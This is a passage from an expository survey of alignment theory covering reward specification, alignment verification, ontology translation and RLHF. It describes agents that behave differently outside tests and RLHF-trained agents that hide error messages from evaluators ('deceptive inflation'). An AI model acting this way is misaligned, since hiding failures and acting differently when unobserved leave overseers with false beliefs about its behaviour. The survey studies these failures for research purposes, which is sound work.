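Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, in which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. This works for four of the six sets. If the owner wants the keys on the hook at least once a day, for example, the engineers can give 1 point each time the robot uses the hook. The robot will use it both times, which is acceptable. The looser requirement doesn't help with "always the same place" or "always different places", because the returns of the two acceptable policies have the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be higher.

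Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It works because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often and how soon the policy earns each one. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality, and computers can solve large systems of those quickly.

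All this matters less than it may seem. The owner would be happy with a robot that always used the hook, and it is easy to reward that policy alone. The missing reward functions are a problem only if the robot has to know everything she would accept, perhaps so that it can switch to the bowl when the hook breaks. Some of the counterexamples are also artificial. In one, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sensibly treats such policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes.

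Engineers can also use richer objectives. If the state includes where the keys were last time, they can reward the robot for using the same place again. The reward function is still Markov, but it applies to four states instead of two. Recording everything the robot has done quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible histories multiplies with every step.

Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, except in degenerate cases, every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional reward function that characterises it. Two scores are enough for the keys. One adds a point for using the hook in the morning and subtracts a point for using it in the evening, and the other does the reverse. If both times of day count equally, the consistent policies score 0 on both, while each mixed policy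 scores −1 on one of them. The owner can therefore require both scores to be at least 0. A robot that tossed a coin each time would also average 0 on both, so this works only for robots that don't act at random.

### Testing a finished robot

Someone who buys a robot needs to know whether it will behave well, not its whole reward function. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counts a robot as exactly aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the person's. The two reward functions don't have to match, since the robot's may rule out policies that she would have liked just as much. Sharing one optimal policy isn't enough, because if the robot's reward is always zero, her favourite policy is optimal under it, but so is every other policy.

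A short test can establish that a robot is aligned with a person if the robot always takes the best action by its own reward function, and if its reward function and the person's are weighted sums of the same features. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a grid on which the person gives 50 points for reaching a green square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which is water. It is enough to ask whether the robot would rather go to the green square than cross more white ones, and whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. Any robot that meets the two conditions and answers yes to both questions is aligned in that grid.

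Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments can be enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward function. The tester has to see everything the robot would do in both. This test always takes two queries, whereas learning the robot's reward function would take more as the number of states grew.

A tester who can only watch the robot act can never be certain that it is aligned, because the robot may choose some of its actions at random. A robot that does the right thing 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 trials. In a driving simulation with an artificial "human", the best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. But a test from a small pilot study of real people's preferences was only 72% accurate, which is far too low for a safety check.

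These short tests work because one reward function governs everything the robot does, inside the test and outside it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents that may behave differently when they are not in a test. He calls a hypothesis about an agent's alignment verifiable if the map from hypotheses to test results is injective at that point, so that no other hypothesis would produce the same results. His theorem has three assumptions:

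1. The tester sees the agent in only finitely many situations.
2. The agent's behaviour may depend on clues about whether it is in a test.
3. Two of the possible hypotheses agree in all the tested situations but differ elsewhere.

So no analysis of the test results can distinguish those two hypotheses. This limit applies even to an agent that is just a short lookup table, unlike the undecidability of checking every program. But the theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption. We can learn little from it about a particular robot until we know whether a badly behaved alternative is a realistic possibility.

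Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent has to get past lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another steers by the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third aims to save steps, so it takes a risky shortcut through the lava whenever the guardrails are missing. All three look safe in the tests. The agent that gets lost has no hidden aim, so a system can pass its tests and fail in use without a plan to deceive anyone.

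How much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use depends on how well it can tell them apart. Let I be the information, in nats, that its surroundings carry about whether it is in a test, assuming tests and ordinary use are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). If the guardrails are the only clue, I is about 0.22 and this limit is about 0.66. The largest difference actually possible in that case is 0.5, because half of the layouts in ordinary use look just like the tests.

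Making tests look like ordinary use therefore helps, but it doesn't address the rare events that Nayebi warns about. A clue that never appears in tests and appears only once in a million uses carries almost no information on average, but it could still trigger a disaster.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification needs evidence from inside the system as well as from its behaviour. He admits that this is unsolved, since an internal feature that looks like good values may only be a rule for passing tests. Behavioural tests can still rule out some agents. If an agent walks into the lava even with the guardrails in place, the tester can reject it without knowing what it values.

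## Translating human concepts into an AI's model of the world

People describe what they want in human concepts, but an agent chooses its actions using its own model of the world. Suppose engineers give the household robot a floor plan with named rooms and reward it for fresh air in the kitchen. The robot later replaces the plan with a more accurate model it has learned, which contains surfaces and air currents but no rooms. The reward still refers to the kitchen, which the new model doesn't contain.

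When an agent changes its model of the world, its original goal may not be defined in the new model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the collection of things and states that a model contains. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

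De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of sensor readings because people care about the world, not the readings. Programmers could avoid the problem this way, since the readings stay the same when the model changes, but a robot rewarded for fresh air at its sensor could just hold the sensor out of the window.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc considers models with finitely many states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The agent has a utility function U for the states of its old model and needs one for the states of its new model.

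His solution is a map φ from the new states to the old ones. To score a new state x, the agent translates it into the old model and looks up the utility there, so the new utility function is U(φ(x)). If a new state has no exact match, φ assigns probabilities to several old states, and the agent averages their utilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map from the old states to the new ones and looks for the pair of maps that best meets two requirements:

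- Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give the same prediction as the state's own model.
- A state and its translation should lead to the same sensor readings.

He measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as the translation gives less probability to what the model predicts. A computer then adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch as far as it can.

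He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It believes that the corridor has four squares, then discovers that there are five. The best φ that the computer found was:

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
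| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

De Blanc observes that translating a square into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the middle square of the five comes back as itself only 28% of the time. Predictions made through the old model are also poor there. A step right from square 3 leads to square 4, but if the agent translates square 3 into the old model, steps right and translates back, it gives square 4 a probability of only 36% and square 5 about 50%. No translation could be exact, because crossing the corridor takes four steps in one model and three in the other. The goal survives because it concerns the right end, which looks the same in both models. A goal of standing in old square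 2 would become a utility of 1 for new square 2 and about a half for new square 3, and it isn't clear that this preserves the intended goal.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It doesn't cover agents whose sensors change or models whose steps have different lengths. It also can't give different utilities to new states that have the same translation. If the old model had only "milk" and the new one has separate states for fresh and sour milk, the robot will value both equally when both translate as "milk".

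### Why a good translation merges states

Merging states is often what we want. The robot's model may record the position of every crumb of sugar in the bowl, but its owner doesn't care where any of them are. Reinforcement learning has a precise test for when merging is safe, called a homomorphism of Markov decision processes. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) credits the idea to Ravindran and Barto.

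*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines a homomorphism as two surjections. One maps detailed states to simplified states, and the other maps the actions in each detailed state to simplified actions. Two state-action pairs may merge only if they earn the same reward and have the same total probability of leading to each simplified state.

Suppose a mug stands on either the left or the right shelf, and the robot earns a point for reaching towards it. After each attempt, the owner puts the mug back on a random shelf. The two positions can merge into one state, "mug on a shelf", if the actions merge as follows:

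| | Reach left | Reach right |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the left | Reach for the mug | Reach for the empty shelf |
| Mug on the right | Reach for the empty shelf | Reach for the mug |

The map sends four combinations to two, so it is not an injection, but the robot loses nothing it needs. The best simplified policy is to reach for the mug, and translating this back gives the best detailed policy. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* gives the general theorem that an optimal policy for the simplified process always translates back into an optimal policy for the original.

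Equally good states may need different actions, so equal value is not enough reason to merge them. The mug's two positions are equally good, but if the robot merged them and kept "reach left" and "reach right" as its actions, neither action would work in both positions. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that merging states by value alone may leave no nearly optimal deterministic policy, whereas merging them through a homomorphism of decision processes does leave one.

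Whether two states can merge also depends on the reward. If the owner had two mugs and one had been her grandmother's, a reward function that reflected the owner's feelings would keep them distinct, but one that counted only cups of tea would let them merge.

### Structure is not enough

If we leave out rewards, we can map every state of the house to a single state, "the world", and every action to a single action, "something happens". This preserves cause and effect, since every action leads to "the world" with probability 1 both before and after merging. But the robot can't use this map to decide what to do. If alignment only required preserving cause and effect, this map would align every AI with everyone. Including the owner's rewards rules out the map, unless she is indifferent between everything the robot could do.

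A map can also be wrong without merging anything. Suppose the owner and her neighbour have identical flats. A map that swaps the two flats is a bijection that preserves every action and consequence, but a robot that used it would tidy the neighbour's flat. De Blanc's method relies on sensor readings to prevent this, so it works only if the readings differ between the flats.

A useful translation must therefore keep the distinctions people care about, attach them to the right things, and be easier to find than the values themselves. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness", which records how good each course of events is. This model represents a person's values perfectly, but nobody could build it without already knowing those values.

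Category theory, the general mathematical study of structure-preserving maps, can express all this, but new notation alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Types of Relations*, Ott and Jäkel (2025) use category theory to define analogies, such as the one between planets orbiting the sun and an electron orbiting a nucleus. They have to keep their descriptions of each subject small to reduce the number of false matches.

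Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, define a simplification as a map that preserves a system's outputs and one-step behaviour, so it can merge two states only if they have the same output. They prove general results about which properties carry over between the detailed and the simplified system. The framework covers value functions, safety conditions and measures of how similar two states are, for which researchers had often written separate proofs.

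These results are useful once somebody has a working map, but they don't show how to find one or which outputs matter. If the outputs include the temperature of the milk but not its smell, a map can meet the definition and still fail to distinguish fresh milk from sour.

### When people act on a different model

A person's behaviour also depends on how she sees the situation. Someone standing in a bike lane might seem to want a bicycle to hit her, when she hasn't noticed the lane. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a machine has to work out people's concepts to infer their values from what they do.

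In the main example, a woman prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues simulated this with walkers in three small mazes. Some walkers treated gaps in the walls as openings, and others treated them as solid. One learning program inferred only a walker's goals, while another also inferred whether the walker understood the gaps. The programs did about equally well on walkers who understood the gaps. But one walker who didn't understand them could reach its preferred goal in only one of the three mazes. The first program confidently picked the wrong goal for this walker, and the second picked the right one.

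They then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the gaps and which goal the walker preferred. People's answers were much closer to the second program's. This suggests that people take others' concepts into account, though asking about the gaps may have prompted them to do so.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do if it ignores the walker's view. The limit is the largest reward times the largest mismatch between the real maze and the maze as the walker sees it, times γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount rate. The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small mismatch can matter a lot over a long period.

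The second program had an easy task because it already had both ways of representing the maze and only had to decide between them. The program would not have helped if the walker had used a concept it lacked.

### Feedback from a partial view

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when these people see only part of what the system did.

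In one example, an agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty entry may mean that it hid a failure or that it never tried. If the person isn't suspicious enough, her feedback trains the agent to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves the log entry empty. If the person is too suspicious of empty entries, her feedback trains the agent to produce long reports she would rather not read.

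Lang and colleagues describe two failures. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better by making people overestimate it more. In overjustification, it does worse by people's own standards in order to stop them underestimating it. They prove that if each state always looks the same to the evaluator, any policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures when compared with a best policy that doesn't look best. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training favours whatever looks good.

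Modelling what the evaluator believes may not be enough to correct for this. Suppose a robot can put toys in the cupboard or push them under the sofa. The owner sees a clear floor either way and thinks the two equally likely. If she values the cupboard at 10 and the sofa at −10, a clear floor is worth 0 to her on average. It would also be worth 0 if she valued the sofa at 10 and the cupboard at −10. Her feedback would be the same in both cases, so the robot could not use any amount of it to work out which values she holds, even with an exact model of her beliefs.

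The theorem states when this ambiguity disappears. Let Γ be the map that turns rewards for single states into totals for whole histories, and let B be the map that turns those totals into the averages an evaluator expects from what she sees. Her feedback determines the totals, up to a constant added to all of them, if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

Here im Γ contains every set of totals that rewards for single states can produce, and ker B contains every change to the totals that leaves all her averages the same. The condition means B is an injection on im Γ, so two different sets of possible totals never give the same averages. The extra constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

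B only has to be an injection on the totals that are possible. Suppose the owner checks under the sofa every two days and can tell how many times the robot has hidden the toys there, but not on which day. She thinks both orders are equally likely, so her averages would stay the same if "cupboard, then sofa" were worth one point more and "sofa, then cupboard" one point less. But if each day has its own reward and both days count equally, the two orders must have the same total. That change is impossible, so her feedback determines all the totals.

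Alignment theory sometimes requires an injection from possible objectives to the feedback they would produce, but not from wants to actions. Even this condition is stronger than necessary if the same behaviour is best under all the objectives that fit the feedback.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of the software examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four. The theory had predicted ambiguity in the case that failed and in one that succeeded, and they attribute that success to luck. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small enough error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred objective. But in a complex environment, people don't form beliefs about every detail of the state, so a realistic model of an evaluator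 can't include beliefs at that level of detail.

### Translating features

Lang and Forré therefore suppose that people judge behaviour by a limited number of features. Each course of events has a true strength for each feature, the evaluator forms a belief about those strengths, and her score is a weighted sum of what she believes. In one of their examples, a child scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lesson | Child's score |
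|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 show that a non-linear plot is worth 2 and a moral lesson is worth −1. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict what she will think of any story, if these are the only features that matter and the developers know how she perceives them.

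An evaluator who never notices a feature reveals nothing about how she values it. If a programmer overlooks a security flaw in every piece of code she scores, her scores are consistent with her liking security flaws. Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a flaw resolves the ambiguity, even if she still misses the other flaws, provided that the developers know which flaws she missed.

Nobody has a full list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré ask when an AI can use its own features instead. Suppose a robot records how many hours the kitchen window and the bedroom window are each open, while its owner cares about total hours of fresh air, which she values at 3 points an hour. Adding the robot's two numbers translates its features into hers. Her value of 3 points an hour translates in the opposite direction, into 3 points for each hour that either window is open. The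 two scores are the same because 3 × (kitchen + bedroom) = 3 × kitchen + 3 × bedroom.

An ontology translation is a linear map from the AI's features to the person's. A morphism of belief models is a map that carries the person's weights over to the AI's features. Both maps have to fit the person's beliefs as well as the facts. If a robot's owner wrongly thinks a window was open for two hours, the robot's record of her belief must translate into two hours of fresh air.

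They prove that the AI's model can represent every set of values that the person's model can, along with the feedback those values would produce, if and only if a morphism exists. An ontology translation that fits her beliefs guarantees a morphism, as long as the AI's model doesn't rule out the translated weights. The translation doesn't have to be an injection. The one for fresh air isn't, because it maps both two hours in the kitchen and two hours in the bedroom to two hours of fresh air.

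Nobody has to write the translation down. If it exists and the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the AI's model, any weights that reproduce the feedback will also score all other behaviour correctly. But a more detailed model often needs more feedback. Suppose the owner gives 6 points to a day on which each of two windows was open for an hour. She counts only total hours of fresh air, so this score is enough to show that each hour is worth 3 points. The robot counts each window's hours separately, so its weights could be 3 and 3, or 6 and 0. It needs a score for another day, on which the windows were open for unequal times, or advance knowledge that she doesn't care which window is open.

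Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as the features. This has some support, because researchers have found that such models represent many human concepts linearly. Simulating the evaluator's mistakes is much harder. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it, but they call this part of the proposal speculative. They also note in their survey that a model can write something false while its internal activity still shows that it is false, so a model told to imitate a mistaken person may produce that person's answers without representing their beliefs.

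### Options that no human concept fits

All these methods assume that human concepts can describe what matters about the AI's options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer questions this assumption for an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. We can't give examples of options we can't imagine, so he considers humans who serve ants, and asks what it would take for those humans to do what the ants want, as described by the ants' own concepts.

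If the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters, they never develop medicine and can't help when disease kills the colonies. If they seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters by any means, they start breeding anteaters to kill. If they may study freely but take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't make an antifungal drug.

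Some of these cases are less difficult than they look. An ant has no concept of an antifungal drug, but it would recognise the result, a living colony. People take antibiotics without knowing how they work, and an AI could likewise use unfamiliar methods to achieve results that people recognise. The anteater farms fail by the ants' own standards, because the humans release anteaters right beside the colonies in order to kill the anteaters, and some eat many ants before they die. The target was badly chosen, although Conitzer is right that the ants could not have foreseen this.

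In Conitzer's last and hardest case, a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" decides that the ants would probably want some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Nothing in an ant's world resembles this. He doubts there is an answer to what ants would want here, because ants that could understand the question would no longer be the same creatures.

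De Blanc's method would give an answer anyway, because φ must match every new state with some combination of old ones. It would at least show a large mismatch, which an agent could treat as a warning to avoid the option. But a mismatch shows only that an option is strange, which doesn't make it bad, so a cautious agent would also turn down options that people would have loved.

Conitzer accepts that the analogy may not hold. People have language and can learn from an AI's explanations, so there may be little of importance that we could never understand. He finds this possible but sees no reason to be confident of it, since even after a century people have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. He also thinks much alignment research concerns less extreme systems, such as an AI that is dangerous mainly because it is fast, and he considers that work important. For the extreme case, he allows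 that people might settle for an AI that leaves some opportunities unused, as long as they acknowledge what they are giving up.
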